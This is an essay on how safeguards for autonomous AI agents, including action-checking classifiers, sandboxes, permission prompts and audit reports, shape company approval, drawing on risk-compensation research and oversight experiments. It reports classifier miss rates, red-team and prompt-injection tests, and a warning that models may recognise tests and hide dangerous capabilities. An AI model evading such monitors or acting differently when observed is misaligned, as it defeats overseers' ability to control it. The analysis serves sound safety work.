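# How the existence of AI safeguards shifts organizational approval of autonomous agents

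## How a company approves an AI agent, and what counts as a safeguard

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, data or accounts, without a person reviewing every action. A coding agent, for example, reads a company's source code, edits it, runs commands and, if the company lets it, deploys the result. Approval means an organization's decision to let its people use an agent, or to let the agent act with less human review than before. Organizations usually consider an agent together with its safeguards, meaning anything intended to prevent or limit harm from the agent, whether a technical barrier, a review by a person or a document such as a policy or certificate.

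The people who approve an agent may never have tested its safeguards. A documented safeguard is one they know only through a written description, report or certificate. This raises the questions of whether such a safeguard's existence affects their decision, apart from how well it performs, and whether anyone tests it again once the agent is in use.

A company can quickly approve wider access for agents as it adds safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine there. Anthropic explains that safeguards and training have made failures less likely and that going without agents now means giving up a lot, though the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Better protection may have justified the wider access,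 but people may also have taken more risk because protection seemed to be in place, which researchers call risk compensation. Anthropic can at least check how well its safeguards work because it builds and attacks them itself, while a company that buys its agent usually has less evidence about them.

### The request

Larkfield is a fictional company of 300 people that sells appointment software to clinics. Its developers already use a coding agent on their laptops. Now the booking team wants the agent to deploy new code to the servers that clinics depend on, and to edit the live database when a deployment needs it. The agent could then wipe out a week of appointments by mistake, whereas its mistakes on a laptop take only an afternoon to fix.

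*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. The essay sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Larkfield's developers would move from approver towards observer, while the agent itself would stay the same. Knowing that the agent writes good code isn't enough to decide whether they should make that move.

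### Who decides, and what each of them looks at

The booking team looks at the work the agent would save. For three months the agent has written code on laptops with few bad surprises, which is real evidence, but about a somewhat different job. Some companies do not let a team take this step alone. *Relevance.ai*, a page in the public handbook of GitLab, which makes software-development tools, describes a platform for agents that work with no person in the loop. GitLab employees cannot sign up on their own; they bring their use case to a central AI team or to their department's AI lead.

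Security reviewers look for ways the agent could do damage or leak data, and they can do much of this by reading documents. GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management* requires a vendor whose cloud software will handle sensitive data to supply an independent attestation, usually a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on a service company's security controls) or a certificate under the security standard ISO 27001. The reviewers also ask for answers to a questionnaire and evidence of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. GitLab runs its own technical tests mainly on higher-risk systems, such as those with deficient controls. Larkfield's only security engineer reads the vendor's SOC 2 report and documentation, and asks which passwords and keys the agent would hold.

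Larkfield's compliance officer looks at the company's contracts with clinics, its duties under privacy law, and what it has already told its auditors about who may change live systems. At some companies this role is only advisory. GitLab's *Architecture Review Board (ARB)* describes a board on which compliance and privacy staff advise, and senior managers from IT, data, security and procurement, among others, decide. The board's remit includes AI tools but excludes research and development tools, so a coding agent could plausibly fall inside or outside it.

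Procurement looks at price, contract terms and whether the other reviews have happened. At GitLab, the security review is part of the purchasing process. But Larkfield has already bought its agent, and moving it from laptops to live servers requires no new purchase. A company that relied on purchasing to trigger its reviews would miss that move, which is the bigger decision. GitLab partly covers this gap by asking staff to report new AI features in products they already use. The security team may then tell them to leave a feature off until a new assessment is complete.

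The administrator who configures the agent may have more practical power than anyone else. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*, a guide to its coding agent, lists settings that override a developer's own, including one that stops developers from skipping permission checks. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, for the rival agent Codex, separates requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. If the safeguard Larkfield's security engineer relied on is only a default, any developer can switch it off.

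Vendors set defaults too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a form of auto-approval would be the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Auto-approval lets an agent act without a person allowing each action. Enterprise customers kept the old default at first so that their administrators could review the change. One customer, Garner Health, had already used a single configuration change to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. On a team plan whose administrator had not set a default, auto mode could become the default with a notice inside the product.

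Approval can come with conditions. GitLab has a label for AI requests that its security team approves subject to conditions or mitigations. When a vendor falls short of the security standard, GitLab also lets the business owner accept the risk, with a written justification, a dated plan to fix the problem and sign-off from a vice-president and IT. A single approval can also cover many actions. According to GitLab (2026), an agent approved for a project can typically write, delete and push changes before anyone has looked at them.

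### What the main safeguards can stop

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files an agent can touch and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both limits are needed: an agent with open network access can send out stolen keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and regain network access. At Larkfield, a sandbox could keep the agent away from payroll, but it could not block bad deployments while allowing good ones once the company had opened the path to the live servers that the team is asking for. Sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, while file-editing tools and outside connectors run directly on the machine. An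 approver learns about these limits from the vendor's documentation, or by telling the agent to do something forbidden and watching what happens. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

A permission prompt asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. In principle, it can stop any action, including a harmful deployment, if the person reads and understands the request. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets administrators choose whether the agent may use each tool freely, must ask first, or may not use it. An approver can confirm from the settings that the prompts are on, but needs usage records or observation to find out whether developers read them.

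An automated action check puts a second AI model in the place of the person answering the prompts. In the version that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a classifier reads the user's messages and the action that the agent proposes, but none of the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it round. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The full check let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Those percentages are miss rates: the share of dangerous actions that a safeguard lets through. (Seventeen percent of 52 is nine actions, few enough that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%.)

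The check blocks deployments to live systems by default, so Larkfield would probably have to write an exception for unattended ones. The published miss rates would then be for a configuration that Larkfield does not run. Anthropic also advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If the security engineer learns these things, it is from the vendor's engineering blog. Codex has a similar check, which OpenAI describes as a separate agent that grades requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses it on its own staff's Codex sessions, alongside network limits and logs that its security team can examine (OpenAI, 2026).

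Human review before release means that a person reads a code change before it goes live. It can catch faulty logic that a sandbox would not. Software can require this review. GitLab (2026), for example, offers scans and approval rules that run on every change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Review misses actions that never become a code change, such as a command that deletes a table in the live database. Approvers can check the repository's settings and the log of who approved what. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on agents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want human approval to remain for high-impact actions. Changing a clinic's live appointment data would seem to qualify.

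Pre-release testing looks for failures before customers get the product. It can delay a release or lead to a repair, but it does not affect an action in progress. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's action check before it became the default, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic says customers should not read that figure as the rate in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Most approvers will see the vendor's summary of such tests. Larkfield could also run its own tests on a copy of its live system.

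A written policy sets out what people, and sometimes the agent, may do. GitLab's *Claude* limits the sensitivity of the data staff may give the tool, and refers to a written risk framework for deciding which features they may use in production. A policy stops harm only when someone follows it or a setting enforces it. Instructions to the agent have the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that they shape what a model tends to do but don't limit what it can do. Approvers learn about the policy by reading it, and may well have written it themselves.

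An outside audit report can expose poor controls at the vendor, such as those over which employees can see customer data, and that may prevent a bad purchase, but it doesn't block any of the agent's actions. Some of the controls it describes work only if the customer does its part, and GitLab makes the business owner responsible for putting those in place. Larkfield's engineer could read a report that found no problems with the vendor and still not know how often the agent deletes the wrong records.

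### Three claims and the evidence for each

Suppose Larkfield lets the agent deploy code unattended, inside a sandbox, with the action check on and the vendor's SOC 2 report on file. A person still approves every change to the database. A critic might say that Larkfield approved the agent because of paperwork. People who say this tend to conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

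One claim is that safeguards are a condition of approval. GitLab's procedures support this in its own case, since its security staff may refuse a purchase when they cannot get enough assurance about the vendor. But written conditions are not always applied. A business owner can accept the risk, and practice can differ from the formal rules, a gap that organizational researchers call decoupling. Better evidence would come from decision records showing how many requests were rejected or delayed for lack of a safeguard, and how many were approved without one. Even if the claim held everywhere, it would not be a criticism, since a company should require protection before it gives an agent access to its servers.

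A more serious criticism is that approvers give more weight to whether a safeguard exists than to how well it performs in tests. Suppose the agent would attempt one dangerous change a month at Larkfield. With no safeguard, twelve a year would reach the clinics. An action check with a 17% miss rate would let through about two, and one with a 40% miss rate about five. If Larkfield could tolerate two a year but not five, it should approve the agent with the better check and refuse it with the worse one. An experiment could show similar approvers the same agent with no check, with a check of unstated quality, and with checks whose stated miss rates range from low to high. If a check's existence matters more than its performance, approvals will rise sharply when any check is added and fall only slightly as the stated miss rate increases. A survey finding that companies with more safeguards grant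 agents more autonomy could not show this, because those companies may also have better safeguards or better agents.

The jump in approvals would not by itself show that approvers judged badly. A check of unknown quality probably catches something, so it is reasonable to allow the agent somewhat more. It would look worse if approvers ignored the check's miss rate when they had it, or never asked for it when they could.

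The last claim is that once a company has accepted a safeguard, nobody tests it again. Re-verification means testing a safeguard after approval, on the system as it now runs. A company could insist on a measured miss rate before approval and never measure it again. GitLab's assessments expire after 12 or 24 months, and a security incident or a new AI feature can prompt a new one sooner. But much of an assessment consists of reading documents, and a newer SOC 2 report is not a test of the customer's sandbox. Anthropic points out that a remotely hosted tool can start behaving differently at any time after a customer has approved it. Checking the claim would require a dated record of tests, alongside the dates when the model, the settings or the connected tools changed. At Larkfield, an entry might show that after the vendor shipped a new model, someone told the agent to delete a dummy table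 and noted whether the check stopped it. The lack of a published record would prove little, because companies have few reasons to publish one.

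## Why a safeguard might change what a company allows

Suppose Larkfield turns on the action check and, a week later, lets its agent deploy code unattended. The check could have led to that decision in several ways. It may prevent enough harm to justify the wider access, or it may make the managers comfortable with more risk. It may be something clinics and auditors expect of a respectable company. It may have resolved an objection that would otherwise have kept the agent off the servers, or it may protect whoever signs the approval form. Scholars developed most of these explanations in other fields, such as road safety and employment law. More than one could be true at Larkfield. They differ in what they predict the managers would do afterwards, especially whether anyone would test the check.

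### Better protection justifies more use

The managers may simply be right. A rough formula gives the harm that a company should expect from an agent over a month:

expected harm = actions × share dangerous × miss rate × average harm

The average harm is the average damage done by a dangerous action that gets through. Without a safeguard, every dangerous action gets through, so the miss rate is 100%.

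Suppose Larkfield's agent attempts 1,000 actions a month, one in 500 is dangerous, and each dangerous action that gets through costs $5,000. With no safeguard, Larkfield should expect to lose $10,000 a month. A check that misses 10% of dangerous actions would cut this to $1,000, or would let the agent do ten times as much work for the same expected loss of $10,000. Managers who were willing to accept that loss for 1,000 actions should be happy to accept it for 10,000.

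But if the agent is now doing ten times the work and the check really misses 40%, Larkfield loses $40,000 a month, four times what it lost with no safeguard. If the agent's workload had stayed the same, even this check would have cut the loss to $4,000. In general, a company that expands until its expected harm is back where it started will multiply that harm by the true miss rate divided by the believed one. If managers think a check misses 1% and it misses 4%, the harm quadruples, even though they were off by only three percentage points. A company therefore needs to measure a safeguard more precisely before expanding this far if its miss rate seems low.

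A rise in harm doesn't prove that the decision was bad. In the example, each action has an expected harm of $10 without a check and $4 with a check that misses 40%. If each action is worth $6 to Larkfield, the company should allow the agent only with the check, even though this raises expected harm from zero to $4 per action.

The formula is crude. Moving agents from laptops to live servers changes how many actions they take, how many of those are dangerous, and how much damage each dangerous one does. If a check tends to miss the most damaging actions, multiplying by the average harm will understate the loss.

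Few approvers could fill in the numbers. Larkfield's security engineer has a miss rate for somebody else's configuration and guesses for the rest. In the managers' defence, people often make sensible decisions with rough numbers, and tests cost money too. It is sensible to skip a test that costs $5,000 and could save at most $500. But this defence gets weaker as the company expands. Larkfield's mistake about the miss rate costs it an extra $30,000 every month, which would pay for a good deal of testing.

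### Risk compensation

Drivers face a similar choice, since they can use a safer car to have fewer injuries or to drive faster. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with the first economic analysis of how drivers respond to safety rules (1970) and Sam Peltzman with a fuller one (1975).

Peltzman studied the safety features that the US government made compulsory in cars in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them: seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the regulations. The result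 he was most confident of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who then took more risks. The figures suggested that regulation had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. A padded instrument panel does not protect pedestrians. Larkfield's clinics are in a similar position to those pedestrians, because the developers get the time that the agent saves, while the clinics lose the appointments when it goes wrong.

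Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the result, objecting to the aggregated death rates and some of the indirect measures in Peltzman's model. After he removed those measures and accounted for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, regulation appeared to reduce deaths, and he saw no evidence of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the devices' engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it.

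In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect, which is true of Crandall and Graham but not of Robertson. Drivers probably offset part of the benefit of safer cars, but probably not all of it.

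How much of a safeguard's safety benefit people lose by taking more risk may depend on what they gain from that risk. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI developers as its main example, reports especially strong evidence of a large effect in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, from studies by Sobel and Nesbit and by Pope and Tollison. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is often noticeably more likely to win, while an airline pilot who flies recklessly saves a few minutes.

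The essay shows this with a small model. Let S be the amount of safety, and C how far a company pushes its use of a technology, measured by what it gains. Let k be the value to the company of doing without the technology, on a scale where disaster is worth zero. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), so the company chooses C to maximize e^(−C/S) × (C + k). Its best choice is C = S − k, or no use at all if S is smaller than k. With k at 1 and S at 2, the company sets C to 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding disaster. If S doubles to 4, it sets C to 3 and its chance falls to 47%. The company is still better off by its own measure, because the larger gain if it avoids disaster outweighs the lower chance of avoiding it.

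This result depends on the gains having no limit. If C has a ceiling, extra safety eventually stops increasing use and reduces the risk as intended. Aviation seems to have gone through both stages. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. A company whose agents do only a small part of the work they could do is probably far from its ceiling.

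Nobody in this model is mistaken about the risk, so risk compensation can be rational for the person who does it. The essay notes that a mistaken belief can make the effect larger or smaller, or leave it unchanged. Risk compensation overlaps with the view that better protection justifies more use, but it also covers changes in how careful people are, which may not be decisions. Larkfield's developers might read database requests less closely once they know that the action check is on. The check would then raise the miss rate of human review without anyone having approved the change.

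Companies have budgets, reviewers and rules to keep them from gradually taking on more risk, so they might offset less of a safeguard's benefit than drivers do. But a company may add a safeguard specifically so that its agent can do more, while few drivers buy a seat belt in order to speed. The offset could therefore be larger than on the roads, and much of it could be deliberate.

### Safeguards as a mark of good management

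In one sociological explanation, the miss rate hardly matters. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so many formal rules and departments when people often ignore the rules. They argued that society regards certain structures as signs of a proper organization, so having them brings money, support and protection from criticism, whether or not they work. A No Smoking sign helps an organization avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and an econometric analysis can reassure investors who have never read it.

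Formal rules can also get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations respond by decoupling the two, keeping the rules while people do the job in whatever way seems practical. Inspection would expose the gap, so these organizations try to minimize it. Outsiders often cooperate, as when accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value. Larkfield might promise its clinics that a person approves every database change. If the developers approve most changes unread, a study of how many bad ones they catch would mainly document that Larkfield had broken its promise.

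Meyer and Rowan wrote that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", because people who are committed to an organization's rules may also work hard to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupling is good or bad overall. One test they suggested for their theory was to see whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. A researcher could run a similar test with AI agents and certificates.

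The accounting scholar Michael Power has applied similar ideas to audits, which the subtitle of one of his books calls "rituals of verification". His phrase "audit society" became popular well beyond accounting, as even Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, observes that auditors have tended to give opinions on a company's processes, because effectiveness is hard to pin down and they worry about liability. He expected their reports to settle into standard, defensive wording. (A Type II SOC 2 report does better than this, since the accountant tests whether the vendor's controls worked over a period.)

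Power also describes regulators, such as Britain's Financial Services Authority, that inspect firms less if they consider the firms' own controls effective. This may use inspectors efficiently, but it gives them fewer chances to notice that the controls have stopped working. A company does something similar when it reviews an agent less because the agent has a safeguard.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happens in US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of her 1992 article. Many of them created grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that these became symbols of compliance, first within organizations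 and then for judges.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges' treatment of employers' policies and procedures related to the outcome of cases. Trained law students recorded this treatment in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Some judges relied on a policy without asking whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Each policy they treated this way was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was similar, about 70%, for each policy that the judge had examined and found adequate.

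*Leopold v. Baccarat* shows how far this could go. The employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

The figures cannot show that the policies caused the rulings, because judges may have decided first and cited the policies afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the association, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. A 2013 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues gives some support for a causal effect. White people and men judged an organization fairer to minorities and women if it had diversity structures,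 even when they saw facts showing that it had disadvantaged those groups. Unlike a judge, however, a manager who approves an agent may have to deal with the failures that follow.

Meyer and Rowan thought their theory fitted schools better than car makers, because customers can inspect a car. It may also fit software companies less well, because a company notices when its servers go down and so would probably discover quickly that a safeguard against common failures was useless. But suppose Larkfield's agent tries to wipe the live database only once a year. If the check misses 10% of such attempts, Larkfield has a 90% chance of getting through the first year unharmed, and if it misses 40%, the chance is still 60%. After a year without damage, the managers would know very little about how often the check misses.

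Some formal structures do change outcomes. Krieger and colleagues point out that affirmative action plans increase the number of women and minority managers when the plans set goals and timetables and someone holds the employer to them. By the same reasoning, a policy on agents might work better if it set a maximum miss rate and someone had to report the actual rate.

### Oversight that makes a faulty tool acceptable

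In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms agencies use in making decisions. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, but that the requirement makes the algorithm seem safe to adopt. An agency can therefore go ahead with a faulty tool without dealing with its faults. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

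Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) share part of this worry. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

Larkfield's security engineer might at first believe that the agent should have no access to the live database. Then someone proposes that a person approve every change, and people start discussing who that person should be. They drop the original objection, even though nobody has shown that a developer could spot one bad change among sixty on a busy afternoon. Because of the safeguard, Larkfield accepts a use that it might otherwise have refused, and perhaps should have. This differs from risk compensation, in which people make heavier use of a tool they already accept.

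Gaube and colleagues think that people can oversee AI effectively if they understand the system well enough to notice trouble and have enough time and control to intervene. Other staff should review results over days or weeks to catch patterns that no one could see in a single output. Oversight should be judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who catches half of the bad changes is well worth having.

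Green doesn't object to useful reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. Gaube and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, which makes that evidence harder to produce but also strengthens the case for requiring it. His argument may carry over imperfectly to companies, since people can't usually choose a different government agency, while Larkfield's clinics can choose different software. The clinics' patients, however, may never have heard of Larkfield, so they may not have a meaningful choice either.

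### Protecting the person who signs

Power distinguishes the risk that something will go wrong from the risk of getting the blame for it, which he calls secondary risk. He argues that people in organizations and professions spend more and more of their effort on secondary risk. University references, for example, have become so bland that employers hire consultants to find out about applicants. Inside organizations, detailed control systems encourage people to avoid responsibility by following formal procedures. Power considers this completely rational for the individuals but worries about its effect on society.

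Larkfield's security engineer gains little if the booking team deploys faster, but she could lose her job if the agent wipes out a week of appointments. If that happened, she could cite the vendor's SOC 2 report in her defense. Meyer and Rowan noticed the same use for econometric analyses, which let managers show that a failed plan had followed prudent procedures. Running her own test would be riskier for her, because if it showed a miss rate of 40% and she approved the agent anyway, she would have created strong evidence against herself. Fear of blame can therefore lead her to want more documents and fewer tests.

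Power considers the objection that avoiding blame and avoiding harm may be the same for a company whose main asset is its reputation, and that it makes sense for such a company to manage that reputation. He replies that the distinction still matters for the individuals inside the company, who believe being blamed would be very damaging to them personally.

If clinics, insurers and courts asked for the check's measured miss rate after an accident, the engineer's safest course would be to measure it. But judges in the employment cases often did not ask for comparable evidence. Krieger and colleagues report that by the end of the 1990s, about a third of opinions relied on at least one policy or procedure without really scrutinizing it.

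### How to tell the explanations apart

All five explanations predict that Larkfield will allow its agent to do more after adding a safeguard, so this result would not be evidence for one over another. They differ in what they predict will affect the approval and what people will do before and after it.

| Explanation | Approval | Effort spent on checking | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational response | Rises as the estimated miss rate falls | Greatest where a wrong estimate would cost most | Follows any change that might affect the miss rate, if a test costs less than the harm at stake |
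| Risk compensation | Rises with the protection people believe they have | Falls once the safeguard is in place | Rare while nothing goes wrong; people become careful again after a visible failure |
| Institutional theory | Rises when the company has the safeguards that outsiders expect | Goes into documents and displays of confidence | Managers renew the document and avoid tests that might expose a gap |
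| Green's argument | Faulty tools get through once a person oversees them | Goes into reviewing single outputs; few people check the reviewers | Rare; a failure leads to new instructions for reviewers |
| Blame | Rises when a document would satisfy a later inquiry | Stops when the file is complete | Happens when a rule requires it or an investigator would ask for it |

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by telling approvers the safeguard's miss rate. If approvers are responding rationally or compensating for risk, they should approve less as the stated rate rises. If they mainly want legitimacy or cover, the rate should make little difference as long as the certificate stays the same. To separate those two motives, researchers could keep the certificate and change who is held responsible for an accident. Approvers who fear blame should decide differently when they are responsible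 themselves, while a company that only wants to look well run should not much care who is. Green's argument needs a separate test, using an agent with a fault that no reviewer could catch. If adding a reviewer still leads approvers to accept the agent, his argument holds for them.

A rational response is harder to separate from risk compensation, because managers can knowingly accept more risk in return for getting more work done. Knowing where people become less careful would help. If developers stop reading even the requests that the action check cannot evaluate, they are relying on the check for protection it doesn't provide.

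How people respond to the offer of an easy test could also help show whether they want to estimate harm or avoid blame. Suppose someone offered Larkfield's engineer a free one-hour test of the action check. She would accept if she wanted to estimate the expected harm, but if she were worried about blame, she would probably first ask who would see the result.

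## Controlled experiments on people and safeguards

No one seems to have offered such a test to real security engineers and observed what they did. Researchers have instead compared people to an automated check and measured how people behave after learning that an AI is accurate or certified.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic compared its action check with people before making the check the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a project built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

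The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Using the testers and the check together would have lowered the miss rate only slightly, from 11.0% for the check alone to 10.4%. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check let through, so 110 would still have got past both. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the same commands may be hard for both to catch.

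Under the expected-harm formula, a company that replaced these testers with the check could allow about 7.8 times as many actions for the same harm. If Larkfield's developers now approve 1,000 actions a month, the agent could take 7,800.

Few companies should act on the figure of 7.8, because it applies only to a company that knew how little its reviewers caught and was content with the result. Suppose Larkfield's managers had thought their developers caught 90% of dangerous commands, and had accepted the remaining harm on that basis. A check that misses 11% would give them roughly the protection they thought they already had, so they would have no reason to allow more actions.

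The testers may also have behaved differently from Larkfield's developers, though it is hard to say in which direction. They did not know the project and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose database is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and a developer who uses an agent all day may see far more than 50 prompts and become more fatigued. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect haste rather than fatigue, if the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts.

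The check probably catches planted, clearly dangerous commands more easily than the mistakes agents make in ordinary work. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic found on actions from real sessions, the check would allow at most 5.9 times as many actions, even if the people it replaced had caught nothing. Anthropic's results for the 1,053 commands also leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command, harmless or not, would have scored 100%.

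Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer. But it published the counts, and the gap between the check and the testers is too large for a modest bias to explain. If real developers caught half of the dangerous commands, nearly four times the testers' rate, the check would still let through less than a quarter as many as the developers would. The study is good evidence that the check stops obviously dangerous commands better than permission prompts do, but it offers little evidence about how much more a company can safely allow agents to do.

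Another of Anthropic's tests shows how easily an approver could overestimate a safeguard. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack coding agents with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or files to hijack an agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running with Anthropic's check. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without the check, so nearly all the protection came from the models. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19% of the time with no restrictions and 5.8% of the time with its automatic reviewer, which therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. (OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.) An approver who saw only the results with the checks on would probably prefer Anthropic's check, although the test gives much better evidence that OpenAI's stops attacks.

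### Whether people check less when the AI is better

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested whether people become less careful when they have a better AI to rely on. He hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had scored. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was. He paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

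The recruiters practiced on 12 applications, eight of them with the AI. The results below cover the remaining 32 applications and only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. These results combine the average for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of the difference each AI made.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
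| No AI | 20.2 seconds | – | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 seconds | 53% | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 seconds | 74% | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 seconds | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI checked less than those with the 75% AI, spending 11 seconds less on each application. But they spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI was the one that stood out, so the experiment is better evidence that people look harder when they know an AI is faulty than that they stop looking when it is good. The extra time that group spent also fell, from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the task to 7.8 in the second.

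The effect on decision quality is much less certain. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the effect on time but not for the effect on accuracy.

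Collins (2024) argues instead, in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters given the 85% AI would have done better to follow it every time, because it would have been right 85% of the time by itself. He also notes that Dell'Acqua's descriptions of the AIs differed in more than the percentage. For example, one AI was described as having made "a few" mistakes and the other "some", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would.

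Dell'Acqua's theory explains how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. A person checks the AI's advice only when they doubt it enough for checking to be worth the effort. A more accurate AI leaves fewer such cases, so some errors the person would have caught get through. For simplicity, Dell'Acqua assumes that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. But recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. If the person is a worse judge than the machine, checking less can be sensible. Larkfield would lose little if developers who catch 14% of dangerous commands stopped reading those prompts, but it could lose far more if they also stopped reading the database changes that they alone are supposed to approve.

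Those changes may depend on facts that only the developers know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 people who had private information relevant to a decision. When people saw the AI's reasoning, brief or extensive, they trusted the AI more, agreed with it more, and relied less on their own knowledge. An agent's explanation of why a database change is safe could have the same effect on a developer who knows that one clinic is halfway through moving its records.

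Experience corrects such misplaced trust, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each. People relied on the AI more when they believed it was more accurate, but they revised that belief at only about half the rate the evidence justified. Their beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who rated the AI 10 points more accurate at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Three good months on laptops could make Larkfield's managers too confident about live servers, and a few failures there might not lower that confidence enough.

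### What a certificate adds

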